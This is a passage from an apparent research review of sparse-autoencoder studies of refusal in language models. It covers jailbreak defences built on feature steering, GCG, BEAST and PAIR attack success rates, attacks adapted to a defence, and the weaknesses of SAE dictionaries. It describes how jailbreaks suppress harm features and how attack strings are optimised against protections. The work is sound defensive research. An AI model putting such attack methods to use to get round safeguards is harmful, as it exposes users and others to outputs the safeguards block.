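| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9 | 63.3 | 60.4 | 60.1 | 82.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 | 70.5 | 70.1 | 63.8 | 84.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 | 74.1 | 67.4 | 77.3 | 82.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.3 | 70.4 | 57.3 | 64.1 | 78.9 |

CC-Delta improved safety by 7 to 17 points within this limit. It could raise the scores to about 99, but only by making the models' answers largely unreadable. It also worked on attacks that were not used to choose the features, where it outperformed dense steering on all four models.

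The side effects differ from those in Phi-3 Mini. At the settings in the table, accuracy on MMLU, which tests factual knowledge, fell by less than three points, while scores on IFEval, which tests instruction following, fell by 7 to 9. Assogba and colleagues found that instruction following declined roughly in proportion to the gain in safety. This makes sense because a wrapper attack instructs the model to play a role or use a certain format, and a vector that makes the model resist those instructions may make it follow others less closely.

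Effective protection usually required amplifying tens or hundreds of features, and few looked like refusal features. The highest-ranked feature in Llama had a label about freedom of speech, and others had labels about musicians, drinks and Java programming. All of the top 25 were less active when a request was inside a jailbreak than when it was made plainly, and most were completely inactive. Assogba and colleagues infer that jailbreaks often work by suppressing features that the plain request activates.

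Position in the text could also explain part of this pattern, since a wrapper usually moves the request further from the start of the prompt and some features may respond to that alone. The top dozen features have unrelated labels but nearly identical average strengths on plain requests, between 10.8 and 11.9, which would be surprising if each responded to a different aspect of harm. Surrounding the requests with harmless text of the same length would show how much of the shift comes from the jailbreak. The vector reduces harmful answers either way, but if many features respond to position, its success would be weaker evidence about how the model represents refusal.

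### Placing an SAE in the path of an attack

An SAE may hinder some attacks even when no feature is amplified. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal, 2026) replaced the activation at one middle layer with the SAE's reconstruction and left out the reconstruction error. The main tests used about 218 harmful prompts on six Gemma, Llama and Mistral models with 2 to 70 billion parameters.

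The two attacks tested, GCG and BEAST, add an optimised string of characters to the prompt. GCG uses the model's gradients to improve the string, and BEAST searches for a good string without them. Adding an SAE reduced the median success rate across the six models from 55% to 19% for GCG and from 19% to 10% for BEAST.

According to the main text, Saiyed and colleagues adapted the attack to the defence by optimising the strings against the protected model, with GCG's gradients passing through the SAE. But according to the caption to the chart of these results, the strings were made for the unprotected model, which would be a much weaker test.

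Saiyed and colleagues argue that the defence does not work by hiding gradients from the attacker, because the gradients still pass through the SAE. But these gradients can be uninformative. Suppose a feature switches on when its input reaches 2, and the input is currently 1.5. A small change to the string leaves the feature at zero, so the gradient does not show that a larger change would activate it. In GCG attacks on Llama 8B, the SAE slowed the optimisation and worsened its final result, as one would expect if the gradients had become less useful. Less useful gradients cannot be the whole explanation, because BEAST, which doesn't need gradients, also succeeded less often.

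An attacker who adapts to the protection might do better with more than the standard number of optimisation steps. When Saiyed and colleagues tripled the steps on 50 prompts, strings made for the unprotected models did no better against the protected ones. Strings made for the protected Llama model improved a great deal, and their success rate against the unprotected version rose from 24% to 64%.

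The protection depended on how much information the SAE discarded. Strings transferred from the unprotected Gemma 2 9B succeeded 0.9% of the time with an SAE that had about 11 active features per token and 21.2% of the time with one that had about 310. The success rate also rose with depth, from 0.9% at layer 5 to 51.4% at layer 35. These results suggest that compression disrupts the finely tuned strings, and adding random noise of the same size as the reconstruction error might have a similar effect.

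The SAE can also discard part of what produces a refusal. With the SAE at layer 5, Gemma complied with 12.2% of harmful prompts that had no attack string. With the SAE at a late layer, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 23.9%. On ready-made jailbreak prompts, the benefit was smaller and depended on the judge. The average attack success rate fell from 23% to 16% according to one classifier and from 45% to 41% according to another.

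O'Brien and colleagues had earlier tested GCG by amplifying two refusal features at a low setting. Its success rate on Phi-3 Mini fell from 54% to 13%, while the model's MMLU score fell by three points. But they had optimised the attack strings without steering, so the attack was not adapted to it. PAIR, which does adapt, was much harder to stop. It succeeded 91% of the time without steering and 82% with the main feature set to 6. Its success rate fell to 10% only at 12, a setting that severely reduced the model's accuracy. The GCG test used two features and the PAIR test used one, so the type of attack may not account for the whole difference.

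### Comparisons with prompts, filters and dense steering

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) report in their steering benchmark, *AxBench*, that even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders. Assogba and colleagues respond that earlier studies, including *AxBench* and O'Brien and colleagues' work, steered only a handful of features and may have relied too much on automatic labels. The criticism about labels does not apply to O'Brien and colleagues, who chose features by measuring their effect on refusals.

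Prompting is the simplest alternative to amplifying features. In Phi-3 Mini, the system prompt preserved accuracy but raised refusals of XSTest's safe prompts from 22% to 55%, more than amplifying the main feature did at either setting. O'Brien and colleagues' comparison on single prompts is reasonably fair because it shows the side effects of both methods. Assogba and colleagues' reminder prompt beat CC-Delta on Llama and lost on the other three models, but it might have done better if they had used a consistent reminder. They drew it at random from six versions, two of which tell the model to ignore the instructions around them.

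The input filter, OpenAI's moderation service, had higher safety scores than CC-Delta on every model in the table. However, Assogba and colleagues assumed the filter had no effect on the model's usefulness and did not count any harmless requests it might block. Under PAIR, filtering the model's answers also gave better safety than CC-Delta at the ten-point limit, with scores of 36 to 43 against 25 to 36. With a limit of 25 points, CC-Delta reached 63 to 68 on three models and 34 on Gemma 2 9B. A developer could combine CC-Delta with a filter, since the filter works outside the model.

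The comparison with defences that retrain the model depends heavily on how Assogba and colleagues measured fluency. They rated only answers to plain harmful requests, which a defence called Circuit Breakers is designed to disrupt. On Qwen, Circuit Breakers raised safety to 86 and lowered IFEval by about three points and MMLU by about one, but its fluency score fell almost to zero. It therefore looks like a failure on the combined measure, despite its small effect on those harmless tasks. On the two Gemma models, it also seriously damaged instruction following. The retrained models were also trained on more data than CC-Delta used.

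The most informative comparison is between CC-Delta and dense steering, because both used the same layer and training prompts. Dense steering adds the average difference between activations on plain requests and on jailbreaks. CC-Delta did better on three models and was about equal on Gemma 2 9B. Further tests on Llama suggest that the features themselves contributed. Removing either word matching or the statistical filter made CC-Delta worse, and adding word matching to dense steering did not help.

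Even so, CC-Delta had an advantage in tuning because it has two adjustable settings, the number of features and the strength, while dense steering has only the strength. On Llama, dense steering jumped from little effect to severe damage between the strengths tested, so a finer search might have found a better compromise. Assogba and colleagues also did not test the most obvious dense competitor, adding the refusal direction.

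## What the features miss or distort

When features do badly at detection or steering, the cause may be the particular dictionary rather than the idea of studying refusal through features. Positive results may also depend on the dictionary, because a different one for the same layer might have led to a different account of the model. Several groups have therefore tested the dictionaries.

### Training text and the refusal direction

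An SAE trained on the wrong kind of text can miss most of what distinguishes a refusal. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, trained two SAEs on the same middle layer of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a very small chat model. One learned from the Pile, a collection of mostly web text, and the other from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chat models. Both had 32,768 features, saw 400 million tokens and received the text in chat format, so only its content differed. On the usual measures, each did better on its own kind of text, but neither failed on the other's:

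| Training text | Test text | Active features per token | Added loss | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | Conversations | 57 | 0.390 | 81.2% |
| Web text | Conversations | 75 | 0.502 | 75.4% |
| Conversations | Web text | 71 | 0.616 | 74.2% |
| Web text | Web text | 63 | 0.280 | 80.8% |

The gap was much wider for refusal. Kissane and colleagues computed the refusal direction from 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, then computed it again from each SAE's reconstructions of the same activations. The version from the conversation SAE was much closer to the original. To see how many features each SAE needed, they ranked features by how much their average strength differed between harmful and harmless instructions, took the top $k$, and looked for the weights that best rebuilt the direction $r$:

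$$\min_{c_1,\dots,c_k}\; \Big\lVert r - \sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i\, d_i \Big\rVert_2^2 ,$$

where $d_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$. It took more than 32 features from the web-text SAE to do better than a single feature from the conversation SAE.

The features also responded to different text. The conversation SAE's top feature was active at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. The web-text SAE's top features were active at the end of the assistant's answers and on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. Its closest match to the refusal direction was active on harmful words such as "bomb". Kissane and colleagues suggest that harmful instructions are too rare in web text for an SAE to learn a dedicated feature for them. A researcher with only the web-text SAE might conclude that the model refuses by reacting to dangerous words, and would miss the feature for the whole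 request that the conversation SAE finds in the same model at the same layer.

The experiment covered one small Qwen model and one SAE per collection, all with the older ReLU design. It also tested only one refusal direction. Joad and colleagues found that different kinds of refusal have different directions, so an SAE could reconstruct one well and another poorly. But the problem also appears in Gemma 2 2B, the model used in many of the suppression experiments. The project grew out of Krzyzanowski's finding that the refusal direction in that model needed many features in a Gemma Scope SAE.

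### Why base-model SAEs can transfer and still miss refusal

Earlier in 2024, the same researchers published a result that seems to point the other way. In *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, they trained SAEs on the base and chat versions of Mistral 7B and Qwen1.5 0.5B and swapped them. In Mistral's chat model, the base SAE gave nearly the same prediction loss as the chat model's own SAE but used more features per token.

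The transfer study trained every SAE on the Pile and varied the model, while the refusal study kept the model fixed and varied the training text. A base SAE can therefore match a chat SAE even if neither has a good refusal feature. The transfer study also measured average loss over many tokens, which hardly changes if an SAE fails only at the end of harmful requests.

Kissane and colleagues varied both the model and the text used to train SAEs. An SAE trained on the base model with conversations reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model with web text, so the text mattered more than the model for this purpose. The base model presumably already represents something close to the concept of a harmful request, which chat training then connects to refusal.

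SAEs also don't always transfer between a base model and its fine-tuned version. Transfer failed on the first-generation Gemma 2B, whose chat training had changed the weights unusually much, and *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* also found that it depends on the model and the fine-tuning. SAEs also failed on a few abnormally large activations of the other model, mostly at the start-of-text marker and at line breaks. The researchers left these out of their main tests, since they made up less than 1% of tokens. But most of the features that Prakash and colleagues saw switch on in Llama after an ablation did so at the start-of-text marker, so some of them may reflect a poorly fitting SAE rather than a backup mechanism.

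Training SAEs on conversations is the best-supported remedy. In Mistral, fine-tuning a base SAE on 5 million tokens of chat-model activations gave about the same quality as training a new one on 800 million. Training on conversations also recovered most of the refusal direction that the Gemma SAEs in Yeo and colleagues' study had lost, but it helped less with detecting harmful intent in Smith and colleagues' test. McDougall and colleagues did not report how well their chat SAEs rebuild a refusal direction.

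### Refusal in the reconstruction error

A dictionary can reconstruct most of an activation and still miss the part relevant to refusal. For example, if an activation has length 10 and its component along the refusal direction has length 2, that component accounts for 4% of the squared length. A reconstruction that captures 95% of the squared length could therefore miss it completely.

Discarding the error during an ablation can exaggerate a feature's effect, because an SAE can weaken refusals by itself, as it did in Saiyed and colleagues' tests. Running the model on the unedited reconstruction would expose this. Adding the error back can instead hide a feature's effect, because the refusal signal returns with the error and the feature seems not to matter, even if it represents part of the refusal.

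Wider dictionaries and more active features reduce the reconstruction error, and end-to-end fine-tuning penalises the part of that error that changes the model's output. McDougall and colleagues did not test whether either approach preserves refusal. End-to-end fine-tuning averages its loss over tokens, so it would do little for refusal unless the training text contained enough refusals.

### Splitting, absorption and composite features

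In *feature splitting*, several narrow features together represent one broad concept. In Kissane and colleagues' conversation SAE, the two features most strongly associated with harmful instructions were both active at the end of harmful requests, but the second often responded to sexual content. Researchers who suppressed only the first might find that the model still refused sexual requests, and wrongly infer that a separate mechanism produced those refusals. Splitting also makes feature counts hard to interpret. For example, the number of shared refusal features that Yeo and colleagues found depends partly on the width of the dictionaries.

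In *feature absorption*, a narrow feature keeps a general one from activating on the cases the narrow one covers. This can make a harm feature move in the wrong direction during a jailbreak. Suppose an activation has two numbers, the first measuring general harm and the second measuring whatever is specific to fraud. The dictionary has a general feature (1, 0) and a fraud feature (0.71, 0.71), and each active feature adds a penalty of 0.1.

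| Request | Activation | Cheapest description | General feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fraud request | (1, 1) | Fraud feature at 1.41 | 0 |
| Disguised fraud request | (0.6, 0.1) | General feature at 0.6 | 0.6 |

The disguise lowers the model's representation of general harm from 1 to 0.6 but raises the general feature's activation from 0 to 0.6.

*Composite features* join concepts that the model may use separately. In the report's first example, the dictionary represented the activation (0.6, 0.8) with a single "dangerous request" feature because using one feature incurred a smaller sparsity penalty than using two. If the first number represents harm and the second the tendency to refuse, a jailbreak that removes only the tendency to refuse leaves (0.6, 0). If the dictionary has no separate harm feature, the composite's best-fitting strength falls from 1 to 0.36. A researcher who had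 labelled the composite "harm" would wrongly conclude that the jailbreak had hidden most of the harm, although the harm value is still 0.6.

Training on conversations may make a single feature more likely to combine harmful requests with refusals, since the two usually occur together in that data. Kissane and colleagues describe their best feature as active before refusals or at the end of harmful requests, and the examples that activate it most strongly do not distinguish between the two.

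Matryoshka training is meant to reduce absorption, but a test on artificial data suggests that it does not generally recover the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. They trained four kinds of SAE with the right number of features and the right sparsity. When some features were much rarer than others, all four explained about 71% of the variance, but Matryoshka and two others recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, while TopK recovered 43%.

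Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. Matryoshka training found a few more of medium frequency but missed some of the most common. All four designs mostly missed the rarer features, which would include a refusal feature that is rare in the training text. The test does not measure absorption, which depends on one concept implying another, because the artificial features occurred independently. For refusal, nobody seems to have measured whether Matryoshka training makes a general harm feature more reliable.

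Wider dictionaries can represent rarer concepts, but they also split concepts more finely. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) matched features in image models to concepts that people had labelled, then changed one attribute of an image at a time. With larger dictionaries, the matched features could respond less selectively to the change. This may not hold for language models, but it is a reason not to assume that the widest dictionary is best.

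### Different seeds, different features

Training starts from random weights, so a different random seed can lead to a different dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order and matched their features one to one. They counted two matched features as shared if their encoder directions and their decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In SAEs with 131,000 features trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of features were shared. In SAEs with 32,000 features trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M, 42% were shared, and about 35% appeared in only one of nine runs.

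Many features without a match in another run were easy to interpret, so a readable label does not mean that another run would find the same feature. Likewise, a missing refusal feature does not show that the model lacks the concept. Longer training increased the overlap between runs, while wider dictionaries and more active features reduced it. TopK SAEs, which did best on Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, were less reproducible than ReLU SAEs with the older penalty. Shabalin and Piotrowski found similarly low overlap between transcoders.

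Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind team that every SAE in the original Gemma Scope started from the same seed. If similar refusal features appear at neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, the SAEs' shared starting weights may be part of the reason.

The unmatched features may still describe something real. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated how often each feature reappeared. Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable ones were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and tended to respond to fragments of words and punctuation. Removing them did little damage to reconstruction or prediction, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones.

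Individual unstable features rarely reappeared, but together they covered much the same region of activation space in every run. Suppose, for example, that refusal occupies four dimensions. One dictionary has a feature along each axis, and another has features along (½, ½, ½, ½), (½, ½, −½, −½), (½, −½, ½, −½) and (½, −½, −½, ½). Any feature from the first has a cosine similarity of 0.5 or −0.5 with any feature from the second, so none of them match. But both sets span the same four dimensions, so projecting out either set removes the same part of the activations. A claim about the whole group could therefore hold across seeds even if claims about its members did not.

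Gerasimov and colleagues also tried to make SAEs more stable by pooling features from several runs, removing near-duplicates, keeping the features most likely to reappear, and briefly tuning the result. The new SAEs were more stable than ordinary ones and reconstructed activations about as well. But the experiment used GPT-2, which is not a chat model, and choosing features for stability could discard a rare but important refusal feature.

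SAEs with similar overall performance may not learn similar features. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to a change of seed, but that result concerns the runs as a whole. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also distinguishes how an SAE functions from whether its features are reproducible. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space, not a list of the features the model uses. Marks accepts a similar view, comparing SAEs to a clustering method loosely connected to the model's mechanisms, but thinks that approximate descriptions can still be valuable.

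### What labels and scores establish

SAEs can find features with convincing labels even in a model with random weights. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. In many settings, especially with the larger models, features from the random copies had interpretability scores similar to those from the trained models. When the researchers gave the trained model a new random vector for every token, the scores fell almost to chance.

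The random copies still pass on information about which word is present, and an SAE can find it. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \ln p_t ,$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the feature's total activity that falls on token $t$. A feature active on one word scores 0, and one equally active on four words scores about 1.39. Features from random copies generally scored low at every depth, while in trained models the scores rose in later layers. A random copy cannot refuse anything, but its SAE could well have a feature for the word "poison" with an accurate label. An accurate label is therefore weak evidence that a model recognises harmful requests, particularly if the feature responds to only a few words.

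Korznikov and colleagues made the dictionary partly random. In one version, they let each decoder direction move only slightly from its random starting point, keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. On Gemma 2 2B, these SAEs scored close to fully trained ones in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), in classifying concepts with a single feature (0.69 against 0.72), and in editing facts (0.73 against 0.72). For example, the editing test replaces one city's feature values with another's and checks whether the model changes the country but not the language.

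These directions are less random than they sound. A direction of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a learned part of length 0.6. That is substantial, because two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, editing scores fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. Training the directions therefore helps, but partly random dictionaries still score almost as well as trained ones on the standard tests. The researchers present this as a criticism of the tests, not a judgment of SAEs. They did not test transcoders.

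The editing result matters for the suppression experiments because they also search a large dictionary for features whose removal changes the output. A partly random dictionary with tens of thousands of directions might also contain a combination that works. The random-feature controls in those experiments do not rule this out, because nobody searched the random features for the most effective ones.

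Labels describe when a feature is active, so researchers also can't rely on them to predict what changing the feature will do, as O'Brien and colleagues' screening and Kazei's apology feature showed. Even the link between activity and behaviour may hold only for the texts on which researchers found it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* tested features for whether a question is answerable and found that they transferred inconsistently to new subjects. In an informal test on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, *Low resourced languages get jailbroken more can SAEs explain* reports a feature that was more active on refused prompts in English but less active on them in Japanese. One feature is weak evidence, but a researcher who used its English label to predict refusals in Japanese would tend to get them wrong.

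### Small changes to a prompt

Feature readings can change sharply when the model's own representation barely changes. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) replaced or added a single token in short texts, choosing it to disturb the SAE. In the main test, on harmful instructions to Gemma 2 9B, only about 20% to 30% of the most active features stayed the same. When they instead chose the token to make the features match those of an unrelated harmless text, they could nearly double the overlap. They could also switch off about 90% of the features they targeted individually.

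Linear probes on the same models' activations still classified the altered instructions as harmful, and their miss rate rose by no more than 2.3 percentage points in any of the three models tested. The activations therefore still contained most of the information about harm, although the SAE's description of it had changed.

Ordinary rewording affects the features less than deliberately chosen changes do. When Li and colleagues replaced one word with a synonym, the overlap with the original features fell by roughly 30%, but none of the individual features they tracked switched on or off. A strong harm feature might therefore stay active after a synonym swap but switch off after a deliberately chosen change.

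SAE training does not reward stability, so when a jailbreak appears to weaken a harm feature, the change may come from the SAE and not from the model. This is a problem for any study that explains a jailbreak by the features it weakens, especially if the attack uses optimised strings. Running a dense probe on the same prompts would help show whether the model itself changed, and so would testing harmless rewordings of the same length. Li and colleagues expect transcoders and crosscoders to have the same weakness for the same reason, but have not tested them.

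### Checks for a careful study

A study of refusal or reasoning can guard against most of these faults without new methods. It should report:

- The model and text behind the dictionary, along with its reconstruction error on the prompts and tokens studied. For refusal, this includes how well it rebuilds the directions for several kinds of refusal.
- How the model behaves when the reconstruction replaces the activation and nobody edits any features, and whether the main result holds when the error is added back.
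- Results from a second seed and a second width. If the features differ, the study should compare the effects of whole groups and the space they span.
- The narrower features that are active wherever a general harm or refusal feature is silent, with a dense probe as a check before concluding that the model did not register something.
- The same search on a partly random dictionary, and interventions on random features that are active on the prompt and equally aligned with the refusal direction.
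- Complete answers to prompts that played no part in choosing the features, including harmless requests that the model refuses and harmful ones that it answers.
- Readings on harmless rewordings and, where the claim is general, on other languages.
- For chains of thought, tests on text with the same wording but no reasoning, since many supposed reasoning features respond to typical words, and on examples that people have labelled as faithful or unfaithful.
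- For attribution graphs, the share of influence that comes from error nodes, and interventions on the original model, because the graph leaves out how attention patterns form and may not match the model's own computation.
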